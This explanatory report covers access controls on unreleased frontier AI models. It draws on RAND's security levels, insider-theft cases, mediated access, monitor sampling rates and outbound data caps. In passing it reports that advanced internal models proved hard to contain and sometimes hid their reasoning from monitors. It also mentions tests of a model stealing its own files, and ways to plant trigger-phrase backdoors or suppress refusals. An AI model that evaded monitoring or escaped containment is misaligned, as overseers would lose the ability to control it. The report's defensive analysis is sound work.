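# Least-privilege and role-based limits on staff access to unreleased frontier AI models

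## Unreleased models inside AI companies and the security ideas applied to them

Frontier AI models are the most capable AI models of their time. The few companies that train them, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, rarely sell a new model as soon as it works. Staff first use it to write software and run experiments, and they look for its faults. The company decides weeks or months later whether to give outsiders access, and some models are never released. An unreleased model is one that its developer uses internally but the public cannot access.

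An AI company has to decide who inside it may use an unreleased model, and in what form. This covers employees, contractors and automated accounts, which programs use to log in and act on their own. One person might only be able to exchange messages with the model, while another could copy the files that contain it. Computer security specialists have dealt with such decisions for half a century, mostly for banks, hospitals, government offices and armed forces, and proposals for AI companies borrow heavily from that experience.

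### Use before release

This in-house use is usually called internal deployment. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, defined it as making an AI system available for use only within the organisation that developed it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) also excluded systems still under construction, so that internal deployment begins when a system performs real tasks for the company.

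The in-house version of a model often differs from the one customers later receive. Public models are trained to refuse harmful requests and come with content filters and usage restrictions. Kwon and Casper explain that companies relax these safeguards internally because they control the environment and know their users, and because the safeguards reduce performance somewhat. Researchers often work with a helpful-only model, a version trained to comply with any request. An employee may therefore have access to a model that is newer than anything on the market and has fewer safeguards.

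Anthropic delayed staff access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with an unusual ability to find and exploit software flaws. Until then, the company had normally opened an early version of a model to staff once tests during training suggested that it was ready. This time it worried that the model might damage internal systems, so it held the first usable version back for 24 hours. According to the system card (the document in which a developer reports a model's tests and risks), only a small testing group had access during that period. Staff from several teams ran about a dozen assessments in parallel, including one in which security specialists tried to provoke the model into stealing its own files. Research leadership reviewed the findings, and the model became available for widespread internal use on 24 February 2026.

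Anthropic published the system card on 7 April, six weeks later, and even then gave the model only to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, says that frontier companies normally test and revise models internally for weeks or months, and uses Mythos Preview as its example.

The 24-hour review found no evidence that the model was pursuing coherent goals of its own, but the most concerning behaviour was found only afterwards, when staff were using the model under monitoring. Anthropic gave several reasons why the review missed it, including that a small group of testers cannot reproduce the variety of situations a model meets in wide use. Restricting access for a day therefore made the test less informative, although it also kept the model away from most internal systems. Anthropic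 still judged the review worthwhile and said it would repeat it for future models.

### The debate over keeping models internal for good

The company released Mythos Preview only to a few partners. By the autumn of 2026, some people inside the leading companies doubted that its successors should be released outside the company at all. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), a report published by the news site Axios on 24 November, draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. According to these sources, many employees no longer believe that the companies can safely release their strongest internal models, which are far more powerful than the public ones. The models had proved hard to contain in internal tests, and the most advanced sometimes hid their reasoning from the people monitoring it. Some people in the debate want to reserve future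 frontier models for internal deployment, while others question whether the companies should train new ones at all.

A middle position is to keep the model inside the company and let outsiders benefit through products built on it, for instance in science or business software. Something close to this already happens with research results. Mills gives the example of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem that had been open for more than 150 years. A mathematician at Anthropic presented a proof of it with the help of a research version of Claude that the company has not released, so the public received the proof without the model.

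OpenAI answered Mills by pointing to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said more bluntly, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and added that the company is also responsible for how it uses models itself. This is hard to dispute, because employees, contractors and automated accounts could still misuse a model that is withheld from customers. Mills's sources on the debate are anonymous, and the report doesn't count how many people hold each view. It is good evidence that the disagreement exists, but little help in predicting how it will end.

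In April 2025, Stix and colleagues had already predicted, for a different reason, that a growing number of systems would serve only their developers, possibly for the systems' whole working life. A model that can do the work of AI researchers helps its owner build the next model sooner, and a company in a race may prefer to keep that advantage rather than sell it to competitors. Either this commercial interest or fear of release would leave staff, and the programs they run, as the main users of the strongest models. Stix and colleagues wanted companies to write down who may use these systems and under what conditions, with levels of access that depend on necessity and perhaps on security clearance.

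### Where the access rules come from

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, is the classic statement of the idea that access should depend on need. It offers eight design principles for computers that many people share. One is least privilege, which means that each person and each program should have only the permissions the task requires. The tutorial uses an airline to illustrate unequal permissions. A reservation agent can make and cancel bookings for people whose names he can supply, and a boarding agent can also print the passenger list for his own flights. If the reservation agent cannot print such lists, a police request for one has to go to a manager with the authority to answer it.

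Saltzer and Schroeder argued that least privilege limits the damage from an accident or error and leaves investigators fewer programs to examine after a suspected misuse. It needs some of their other principles to work. Access should be denied by default, because a mistake then tends to lock out someone who should get in, and that person soon complains. If the system instead lists only what is forbidden, a mistake tends to let someone in, and nobody may notice. The system should also check every access, and its controls should be easy enough that people apply them correctly out of habit. Saltzer and Schroeder treated these principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, so a design that breaks one deserves a careful second look.

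Need-to-know comes from military secrecy. Armed forces label information by sensitivity and clear people to see it up to a certain level. The need-to-know rule further limits information to people whose work requires it, whatever their rank or clearance. Saltzer and Schroeder cited the rule as an example of least privilege, which limits what people may do as well as what they may learn. For example, an engineer can know that an unreleased model exists but have no permission to run it.

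Companies found the military scheme a poor fit because it was designed to stop secrets from leaking, and a bank worries at least as much about who can alter an account. The common alternative let users pass on access to the files they controlled. Ferraiolo and Kuhn (1992), in *Role-Based Access Controls*, objected that the information usually belongs to the bank or hospital, not to the employees who work with it. They proposed role-based access control (RBAC), in which an administrator grants permissions to roles and assigns people to roles. For example, a doctor can prescribe a drug but cannot pass that power to a nurse, and a pharmacist can dispense the drug but not prescribe it. When someone joins, changes jobs or leaves, the administrator changes that person's roles instead of tracking down individual permissions.

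Banking systems already used roles, without an agreed definition, when Ferraiolo and Kuhn of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote a paper defining them in formal notation. NIST traces its role-based access control (RBAC) model to that paper, and a later version of the model became a US industry standard in 2004.

Separation of duties guards against fraud by preventing any one person from carrying out every step of a sensitive process, and Ferraiolo and Kuhn showed how roles can enforce it. In the standard example, one employee starts a payment and another authorises it. A strict version bars anyone who can start payments from authorising any. Since that may cost a business more than the fraud it prevents, a looser version lets the same employee do both jobs, but never for the same payment. The computer then has to check who started each payment as well as who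 holds which role.

The two-person rule is narrower because it applies to a single action, which takes effect only if a second authorised person approves it. Saltzer and Schroeder described the general idea as "separation of privilege" and credited Roger Needham with pointing out its relevance to computers in 1973. Their examples were the bank safe-deposit box, which opens with two keys, and the nuclear weapon that fires only if two people give the correct command. When different people hold the keys, no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open the lock.

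### Model weights and RAND's security levels

The asset that most needs such protection at an AI company is the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone who copies them can run and alter the model without its developer. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, compared reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra with an estimated running cost of half a cent or less per thousand tokens (words or parts of words). These models are now old, but security plans concentrate on weights because using stolen ones costs far less than making them.

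Much of the discussion uses RAND's scale of five security levels, each defined by the attackers that a developer's defences could probably stop. SL1 covers amateurs, and SL2 covers most professional hackers looking for easy targets. SL3 covers criminal syndicates and insiders, SL4 most standard operations by the leading state hacking groups, and SL5 most of the few operations to which the most capable states give top priority. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 out of reach. The step to SL3 is the important one for staff access, because a company can meet the first two levels without any defence designed against its own employees. RAND nevertheless counted insiders among the biggest risks to a company at SL2.

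### How a frontier lab differs from a bank or a ministry

The older principles were developed in workplaces where the protected asset was mostly separate from the tools staff used. A ministry can lock away a secret file and most of its officials will work as well as before. At a frontier lab, the protected asset is also a tool that staff use all day. Anthropic wrote that its employees used Mythos Preview widely in the later stages of its development and found that it completed harder tasks than earlier models, and did so more reliably. Kwon and Casper report that, even before Mythos Preview, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said AI wrote about 90 per cent of the company's code.

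Least privilege limits access to what a task requires, which is hard to determine for an unreleased model. The newest model would speed up nearly every task in the company, but an engineer could still do most of them more slowly with the previous model. A strict reading of the principle would deny that engineer the new model, while a generous reading would allow almost everyone to use it, so the limit would have no effect. Saltzer and Schroeder's airline example avoids this problem because a passenger list doesn't help a reservation agent do their job.

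Permission to use a model is also much broader than a permission at a bank. In Ferraiolo and Kuhn's example, a teller records a deposit through a fixed procedure that touches particular fields in a particular file, and the bank can state in advance everything the teller can do. A model accepts any request that someone can put into words. The scope of the permission can also change, whereas Ferraiolo and Kuhn could assume that a role's permissions stay fairly constant while people come and go. At an AI company, an employee with the right to use "the current internal model" may gain, from one week to the next, the ability to find unknown flaws in major operating systems without any change in role.

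Unlike a bank's ledger, an unreleased model can also take actions. Kwon and Casper list powers that companies may give to internal systems and never to external ones, such as reading private code, launching training runs and working with other AI systems. An internal model with these powers needs its own permissions. Applying the 1975 principle of least privilege to a model is a modest extension, because Saltzer and Schroeder wrote it for programs as well as people.

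People can use a model without being able to read its weights, just as they can use a search engine without a copy of its index. RAND noted that most uses do not require free access to the full weights, so a company can in principle let a large staff work with a model while very few people can reach the files. The 32 experts RAND interviewed from government, the security industry and AI companies disagreed about how few. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with authorised access falls sharply, for example to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. RAND's view was that narrower and safer ways of reaching the weights would make this disagreement much less important, since the number of people with access matters less when none of them can easily take a copy of the weights.

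## What can go wrong through staff access

An employee who can only exchange messages with a model cannot steal its weights, but may still be able to use it to help carry out a cyberattack. A company therefore has to know which harm it wants to prevent before it decides which permission to withhold. The main harms are theft of the weights, misuse of a model without safeguards, tampering, use of a powerful model to serve a faction or a leader, and accidents by honest employees.

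### The permission behind each harm

To steal a model, someone needs permission to read the files that hold its weights and a way to move them out of the company. Frontier models take up terabytes, and RAND noted that this size makes copying easier to notice or block. To run the stolen files, the thief also needs computers and the model's architecture (the design of its network), which the weights may reveal. RAND cited press reports that models from Meta and Mistral had leaked, and judged that at least one of the two was among the strongest then in existence.

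To misuse a model without safeguards, staff only need permission to send prompts and read the replies, if the model complies. The choice of model therefore matters as much as the kind of access. Someone who wants help with a pathogen may get more from an old helpful-only model than from a new one that refuses. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on the security of internally deployed models, lists several types that companies keep in-house, including helpful-only models and models given extra training on hazardous material to find out how dangerous a model could become after release. Researchers also train some models to cheat or deceive so that they can study the behaviour.

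Staff may be able to tamper with a model without reading its weights. Someone who can edit the training data or code could weaken the model's refusals, or teach it to behave differently when a secret phrase appears in a prompt. The change stays in the model after the company withdraws the person's access, and customers receive it if the company releases the model. RAND's security levels cover only the theft and copying of weights, not tampering or misuse through legitimate interfaces, so a company at SL3 could still be easy to sabotage from within.

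Stix and colleagues warned that a company whose AI speeds up its own development could, without being detected, accumulate enough power to disrupt democratic institutions. A faction inside the company, or its leader, could use that advantage for private ends. Doing so would require permission to run a powerful model at large scale for a long time, and probably some control over who sees the logs. Senior people may legitimately have both, so limits on ordinary staff do little to prevent misuse by executives.

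An honest employee can cause an accident with any permission, and broader permissions allow worse accidents. An employee with write access can ruin a training run with a typing error. An engineer who lets a model act through their account may give it permissions that nobody meant it to have. Narrowing the account's permissions would help in that case, but checking the engineer's loyalty would not.

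### Malicious, coerced and impersonated insiders

Security specialists use the word "insider" for anyone with legitimate access who misuses it, by choice or under coercion, or whose account an outsider has taken over. These cases can cause the same damage, but the defences against them differ.

A malicious insider has time to plan and often knows which actions the company records. Background checks may screen out some malicious insiders, and monitoring may catch others.

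Background checks are much less effective against coercion, because the pressure may begin years after the person was hired, for example with a threat to relatives abroad. A company can make it safe for employees to report such threats. It can also narrow their permissions, which protects employees as well as the company, because an engineer who cannot copy the weights is of little use to someone who wants them.

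A staff member who is impersonated may have done nothing wrong and may not know about it. The useful defences against impersonation are technical, such as physical login keys and company-managed laptops. Monitoring is also more likely to catch an intruder than an employee who slowly misuses a familiar system, because an intruder tends to use an account differently from its owner.

### Why headcount matters

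Suppose that N people hold a permission and that each independently has the same chance p of becoming compromised in a year, in any of these three ways. The chance that a given person is not compromised that year is 1 − p, and the chance that none of them are is (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one compromise is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^N.

The table shows the result for several values. They are illustrative and do not come from measurements at any company.

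| Yearly chance per person (p) | 10 people | 50 people | 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 9.5% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 63% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 39% | over 99.9% |

If each person with access independently has a 0.1% chance of causing a compromise, cutting access from 1,000 people to 50 lowers the chance of at least one compromise from 63% to 4.9%. Cutting it to 500 would lower the chance only to 39%. A company should count the people with access separately for each permission, since a thousand people might be able to chat with a model while only ten can read its weights.

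The assumption of independence is doubtful. A single phishing campaign can reach the whole staff, and a foreign intelligence service can approach several people at once. Suppose nobody is at risk in nine years out of ten, but in the tenth a campaign gives each person a 1% chance of compromise. The average p is still 0.1%, but the yearly chance of at least one compromise is about 10% with 1,000 people, instead of 63%, and about 4% with 50 people. Reducing the number of people with access still helps, but by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 13. The campaign year is also worse than the simple formula suggests, because an average of ten people out of 1,000 are compromised. Several compromised employees could defeat a safeguard that depends on a second person's approval, as could two who collude.

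Employees do not all carry the same risk. When each person's chance of being compromised is small, the total chance is roughly the sum of these, so removing access from 500 people whom nobody would target changes little. Attackers can also adapt to a cut in access. If they concentrated on the remaining 50 people and raised each one's chance of being compromised to 2%, the chance of at least one compromise would return to about 63%. This case is pessimistic because the company can adapt too. With the same budget, it can spend twenty times as much on protecting each of 50 people as on each of 1,000. The formula gives a good reason to limit the most dangerous permissions to a small group, but a company cannot use it to decide how small that group should be.

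### What the known cases show

A realistic value for p would have to come from experience, little of which is public. The best-documented case is that of Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*, Ding uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential information to a personal Google Cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The pages described Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer. During the same period, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and began founding another. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

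A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. In August, the judge upheld the theft convictions but threw out the espionage counts, finding too little evidence that Ding intended to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). Ding received a prison sentence one day short of a year, nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). He is appealing. The defence had described the material as personal notes, and The Wire China reported that prosecutors offered no evidence that he forwarded the secrets to anyone.

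The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Yet the uploads continued for about eleven months, which suggests that a careful thief could have done at least as well.

In OpenAI's best-known case, which has not reached trial, prosecutors allege that Abdulrahman Alfozan, who had worked there as an engineer since July 2025, hid an audio recorder in an executive conference room he had no authority to use. OpenAI staff found the recorder on about 30 September 2026, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television, according to the complaint summarised in the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI said it had no indications that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or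 customer data, according to Tucker's *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device* (2026).

Prosecutors have since said that Alfozan uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential files, according to *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (Moon, 2026). His lawyer wrote in a motion for release that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence to support the theory that he was stealing trade secrets, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). A magistrate judge granted his release on a $1 million bond in November, and prosecutors went back to court on 3 December to have it revoked, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*. If the bugging allegation is true, no access tier for a model would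 have prevented it, because the recorder would have picked up what executives said about the company's research regardless of what its owner's account allowed.

OpenAI has also accused a former employee of sending more than 100 confidential files about an unreleased device to personal accounts before returning to Apple. Apple denies the claims and says its own review found no supporting evidence, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Claims Ex-Employee Sent 100+ Secret Device Files to Personal Accounts* (2026).

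In all three cases, the accusers describe someone who had another job or venture in prospect. Prosecutors say a member of the Saudi royal family repeatedly tried to recruit Alfozan to an AI venture, according to ABC News' *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room planned to fly* (2026). His lawyers say he always planned to return to the Bay Area after paternity leave. Three cases are too few to establish a pattern, but they give a company some reason to review the permissions of staff who are about to leave.

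The record is too thin to estimate p. It consists of one conviction under appeal, one pending prosecution and one disputed claim. Ding's case is about chips and data centres, and none of the three involves the weights of an unreleased model, misuse of a helpful-only model, sabotage of training or coercion. Such incidents may be rare, or companies may miss them or deal with them quietly. Better reporting might not make them public, because Maheshwari and colleagues intend their indicators of insider threats mainly for confidential submission to regulators.

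### The case for worrying about outsiders and mistakes instead

Several known security failures at AI companies involved no disloyal employee. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes a 2023 incident in which a hacker reportedly broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about its technology. In March 2026, Anthropic revealed information about Mythos Preview too early because it had misconfigured its web content management system. Later that month, it accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. In April, outsiders used a contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview itself.

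The essay puts the security of frontier companies at roughly SL3, which is too low to stop leading states. Outside attackers are also getting faster. By its figures, the time between the discovery of a software flaw and a confirmed exploit fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours in 2026. If this is right, watching its own staff is probably the wrong place for a company to spend its next dollar.

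The disclosed incidents support this view, but they are a skewed sample, because a theft by someone with permission to open the files may never come to light, while a leaked web page is visible to the public. Outsiders and insiders are also harder to separate than the argument implies, because an attacker who steals an engineer's login gets the engineer's permissions. Limiting the number of staff with access leaves fewer logins to steal, so it helps against outsiders too, even if background checks do not.

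If outsiders and mistakes are a larger danger than disloyal staff, a company should base its access tiers more on the damage a stolen account could do than on how much it trusts the account's owner. A loyal executive's account would be one of the worst risks if it had broad permissions, because attackers would gain the most from it. The company should spend money on physical login keys and permissions that expire quickly before it pays for deeper background checks.

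Elaborate access schemes are also easier to misconfigure. Every tier adds rules that someone can set wrongly, so a few tiers that deny access by default may be safer than dozens of narrow ones that nobody has time to check. This conflicts with least privilege, which favours many narrow permissions. *Closing the AI Security Gap* offers a partial solution by recommending the strongest protection for internal models that pose more risk than the company's best public one. To find them, a company needs an inventory of all its internal models, including any modified copies of public models that a small research team may have made and never tested for dangerous abilities.

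## What a person can do with a model, from chat window to raw weights

A company has several options between giving someone a chat window and giving them the weight files. It can let them use the model without its content filters, use a version that never refuses, see the numbers behind its answers, retrain it through a service, or run their own programs on the machine that holds the weights. Each of these gives more control over the model than the one before it.

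The danger of giving a person access depends on the version of the model as well as how much control they have over it, so more control does not always mean more danger. A permission therefore needs to specify both the form of access and the version.

### The versions a company keeps

Helpful-only models are one of several kinds that stay inside a company. *Closing the AI Security Gap* also describes infrastructure models, which a company builds for its own use and never expects to release. Some do AI research, and others monitor other models for misbehaviour. Researchers also train models to cheat or deceive, and call them "model organisms", a term borrowed from biology. Permissive versions help specialists whose legitimate work resembles an attack. OpenAI trained GPT-5.4 Cyber to be better at security work and to refuse less, while GPT-5.5 Cyber mainly refuses less. Vetted security specialists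 outside the company can use both.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) includes a public inventory that sorts the company's models into broad groups. The internal-only group covers models that produce training data, score answers during the training of other models, or serve research. Anthropic wrote that none of them was more capable than Claude Opus 4.6, its best public model at the time. These groups are too broad for setting permissions, because an administrator has to know which versions lack refusals. Anthropic may keep a more detailed list privately. Any list also goes out of date quickly. For example, Anthropic gave its staff access to Mythos Preview that same month.

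### One request through mediated access

Most staff can work through mediated access, in which a service checks, limits and logs each request to a model and keeps the weights out of reach. For example, an engineer might ask an unreleased model why a training program keeps crashing. The request's route, outlined below, combines measures that RAND and Anthropic describe separately, and the details will differ between companies.

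The engineer first logs in with a company laptop and a hardware key. The key works only with the genuine login page, so a fake page can't use it to capture a working login. The service can also reject requests from outside approved networks, which makes stolen login details useless on an attacker's own computer. The service then checks whether the engineer's role includes this version of the model and this form of access, and refuses the request unless a rule allows it.

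Next, a separate model called a blocking classifier checks the prompt for prohibited content. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes such classifiers for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic trained them on artificial examples of prohibited, borderline and harmless exchanges, and at first they blocked only material on biological weapons. A question about a crashing program passes, and the prompt goes to a server that holds the weights in memory and calculates the answer one token at a time. The classifier also checks the answer and can stop it.

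The engineer receives only text, and the service records the account, model version, time, prompt and answer. For access to weights, RAND recommended a log that accepts new entries but no edits. The same precaution makes sense here because it stops an intruder from erasing the record of what they did. Monitoring programs that review the log later can be more accurate than the live classifier because they can take longer, but by then the engineer already has the answer.

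A log only helps if someone or something reads it. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) gives unusually exact figures for how much internal use was monitored. One automated monitor read the model's reasoning and answers for most internal users. It covered all such traffic from the most common agent tools and 5 per cent of other traffic with signs of tool use. A second monitor, which also read the prompts, sampled 25 per cent of the actions from the common tools and 0.2 per cent of other internal traffic with signs of tool use. Researchers then read about 50 transcripts a week.

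These monitors look for misbehavior by the model, so they may miss an employee who misuses an obedient one. Anthropic uses other programs to screen much, but not all, of its internal traffic for subjects such as bioweapons. Mediated access also fails if staff can bypass it, so RAND wanted every interface to a highly capable model to be subject to the limits and monitoring.

### From safeguarded chat to a helpful-only model

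Safeguarded access, through chat or the API that lets programs send the same requests, is enough for most coding, analysis and writing. A user can do harm with it by tricking the model into ignoring its safety training. A user can also copy some of the model's abilities by collecting a huge number of answers and training another model on them, which is called distillation. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) gives the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese company that OpenAI suspected of distilling its models. Safeguarded use leaves a more readable record than any other level of access, because the prompts show what the user was trying to do. Distillation is harder to spot among staff than among customers if many employees already run AI agents that send thousands of requests a day.

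Some staff need the classifiers off. Classifiers inevitably block some legitimate requests from people who work on biological risks, and testers need to see how the model behaves without classifiers. The model's trained refusals still apply, but an attacker has one less layer to defeat. For vetted customers, Anthropic lifts only certain classifier actions, keeps monitoring use and can switch the classifiers back on. A company could do the same for its staff. It could also let the classifier flag requests without blocking them, so that reviewers can still use the log to find exchanges worth checking.

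Staff who measure dangerous abilities need a helpful-only model, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have answered. They also use such models to make test material. Anthropic prompted one to play a misaligned AI and used the results to check its monitors. A person with bad intentions doesn't need to know how to get around refusals when using a helpful-only model. Chat logs still record every word, but they are harder to interpret because a tester's question about growing a pathogen looks just like a criminal's. A reviewer therefore has to know what the tester was assigned to work on.

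Strict limits on who can use a model, and where, can partly replace refusals. Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work that refuses less, is open only to people with at least a Secret clearance working on accredited networks. In February 2026, Anthropic did not monitor how they used the model, so the company had to rely on the customer to notice misuse.

### Token probabilities, activations and fine-tuning

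Before a model picks each token, it assigns a probability to every possible token. A chat user sees only the chosen tokens. Researchers use the probabilities to measure how well a model predicts a text, which helps them compare versions. An attacker can also learn more per query from the probabilities than from the text alone. Hurel and colleagues place access to the probabilities one level above access to ordinary answers, and cite research in which Nicholas Carlini and others stole part of a production language model through its public interface.

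Activations are the numbers that pass between the layers of a model while it processes an input. Interpretability researchers, who study how a model arrives at its answers, read activations to learn what the model represents at each stage, and alter them to see what changes. An attacker with the same access can look for the part of the computation that produces refusals and suppress it. A reviewer can see from the log which inputs someone ran and how much data came back, but cannot read millions of numbers the way they read a conversation.

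Fine-tuning continues a model's training on new examples. When a company offers it as a service, the user uploads the examples, and the company's servers train a new version that the user can query but not download. Teams need fine-tuning to adapt a model to a task, to study how bad behaviour arises, or to find out how dangerous a model could become. Fine-tuning can also remove safeguards. Anthropic thought this was probably easy, and doubted that a model could pass its tests for resistance to misuse if untrusted users could fine-tune it without moderation.

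An employee who isn't allowed to use the helpful-only model could therefore train one. To keep permission to train a model separate from permission to use the helpful-only one, a company has to screen the training examples or test the new version's refusals before anyone uses it. The service leaves a good record if it keeps the examples and lists the new version in the inventory, but examples that look innocent may still teach the model to react to a secret phrase.

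### Running code beside the weights and copying the files

Some researchers need to run their own programs on a machine that holds the weights, for instance to try a new training method or find out why the model runs slowly. Such a program can read every weight, so the company has to control what leaves the machine. RAND suggested two ways to do this. Researchers could send in any code and data but receive only a small amount of output, or they could have unlimited output in a room whose computers have no outside connection and which no electronic device may enter or leave. The company can record the code and the amount of output, but it cannot be sure what the output contains, because a program could hide weights in what looks like a table of results.

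Very few tasks, such as setting up a new data centre, require someone to read or copy the weight files themselves. RAND wanted several people, including a senior executive, to approve each such copy. If a thief gets the files out, the company's log shows the copying but not what the thief does with the files on their own machines.

### How outbound limits slow a theft

An outbound bandwidth limit caps how much data can leave a machine or network in a given time. The time needed to steal a model is the size of its files divided by that rate. Using the example of a 1-terabyte model (1,000 gigabytes, or GB), RAND suggested a cap of 400 kilobytes an hour for a research server, or a quota of 1 GB a month for each researcher, with perhaps 50 accounts in total.

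RAND also warned companies not to rely on the full size of the files, because a thief can store each weight less precisely, in four bits, and still have a good model, or can take only part of the files. Companies should therefore assume that the useful size is at most a tenth of the full size. The table gives the resulting times, with an uncapped line for comparison.

| Outbound rate | Full 1 TB | Useful 100 GB |
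|---|---|---|
| No cap, on a line of 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes | 80 seconds |
| 50 researchers with 1 GB a month each | 20 months | 2 months |
| One researcher with 1 GB a month | 83 years | 8 years |
| 400 KB an hour | 285 years | 29 years |

The cap hardly affects someone who reads results on a screen. RAND estimated that a researcher can read at most about 100 bits a second, and the cap of 400 KB an hour is almost nine times that. Collusion is a bigger weakness. Fifty researchers, or an intruder who controls all their accounts, could take a useful copy of the model in two months, so the company also has to watch for accounts that use their full quota every month.

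A cap on output is harder to apply to a model that the whole staff uses. For SL4, RAND proposed limiting the total data that leaves the protected machines in a year to about 5 per cent of the size of the weights. For a 1 TB model that is 50 GB, or about 12.5 billion tokens at four bytes each. Shared among 1,000 employees, that is about 34,000 tokens per person per day, which an engineer with several AI agents writing code could easily exceed. The company could keep the agents and their code inside the protected data centre, so that most of the text never leaves it. The experts RAND interviewed argued heatedly about output limits. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and a severe obstacle.

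### From RAND's advice to Anthropic's controls

In 2024, RAND advised companies that wanted to reach SL3 to authorise fewer people, harden the interfaces, and keep fewer copies of the weights, in a small number of centrally managed places. Researchers should not be able to make extra copies for convenience. RAND recommended letting at most 100 people run their own code with limited output (although its quota example assumed 50 accounts), 50 work on the isolated network, and 20 make copies. It based these caps on consultation with experts, not on data on thefts, and they may be too tight for a company that has grown several times over since 2024.

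When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it reported that its limits on outbound data were still preliminary and more experimental than its other controls. Setting them was immediately useful because the company first had to find out how data was leaving its systems. It expected to lower the limits until it would be very difficult to steal the weights unnoticed, and thought it might eventually have to move the weights to networks with no outside connection. Anyone who needed access to the weights had to give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expired automatically.

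By February 2026, Anthropic had published a list of ten controls, with outbound limits first. Others prevent cloud systems from writing weights to storage outside the protected area, allow only approved software to run on staff computers, and require holders of powerful cloud accounts to log in again every hour. Anthropic said the outbound limits made a large theft slower and easier to detect. It did not publish the cap, so outsiders cannot work out how long a theft of Claude would take. In April, Anthropic listed the same controls in its report on Mythos Preview.

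These controls have a gap at the highest level of access. Anthropic does not claim that they withstand "sophisticated insiders", whom it defines as people who have, or can request, access to systems that process weights. Anyone who runs code alongside the weights or copies the weight files fits that definition. RAND's SL3 covers insiders, so Anthropic's stated aim is lower on this point, though the company is open about it. *Closing the AI Security Gap* mentions some evidence that OpenAI may be taking similar steps, but finds less public detail about them.

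### RUSI's matrix for outside testers

The most detailed published scale of access levels covers people outside the company. It comes from a report that Hurel and colleagues wrote for RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, with support from Google. They consulted 39 experts about the risks of letting independent evaluators test closed models. Their matrix rates eight kinds of access against eight risks. A high rating means an attack would be much harder without that access. Medium means the access helps appreciably, and low means it contributes little or only indirectly. The table shows part of the matrix, with a dash where there is no rating.

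| Kind of access | Theft of the model | Tampering | Getting round safeguards | Accidental exposure | Access that outlasts its purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and answers | Medium | – | High | Low | Medium |
| Reading internals | High | – | Medium | High | – |
| Changing internals | Medium | High | High | Medium | High |
| Training data | – | Medium | Low | High | – |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium | High |

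Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative, and consider the power to change a model's internals the most dangerous kind of access overall. The infrastructure row covers people whom a ranking based on model use can easily leave out, such as those who maintain the servers. They may never have sent the model a prompt, but the matrix describes their kind of access as the hardest to detect and revoke.

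Much of this also applies to staff, since weights are just as valuable whoever takes them. But an evaluator's access has a defined task and an end date, while an employee's has neither unless the company sets them. Employees may also hold several kinds of access at once, and rating each kind separately misses the risk of combining them. For example, someone who can read test results learns where the safeguards are weak and can then exploit those weaknesses through the chat window.

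The matrix also has no row for a helpful-only model. Such a model has no refusals to get around, so the medium rating the matrix gives prompts and answers for causing real-world harm is probably too low. A company adapting the matrix for staff should also split the row on changing internals, which covers both fine-tuning and direct edits to the weights. A fine-tuning service can keep the training examples for later inspection, but direct edits may leave no comparable record.

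### Why research strains the API-only ideal

Access would be simplest to control if all staff used models through an API and nobody touched the weights. Interpretability research makes this difficult because it needs large amounts of data from inside the model. If a model has 100 layers and each passes on 10,000 two-byte numbers per token, saving all of these activations takes 2 megabytes per token, compared with about four bytes for the token's text. A researcher with RAND's quota of 1 GB a month would use it up on 500 tokens, or about a page of text. The researcher could analyse the activations on the protected server and take out only the conclusions, but would then need permission to run code beside the weights.

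RAND noted that popular software for debugging and interpretability gives full access to the weights, so it meets none of the restrictions RAND recommended. One alternative it suggested was a set of functions that the security team has checked. For training research, one function would accept an input and return the output of the model's final layer. Another would accept a signal about how that output should change and return the corresponding signal for the input. A researcher could then train components around the model without seeing its weights.

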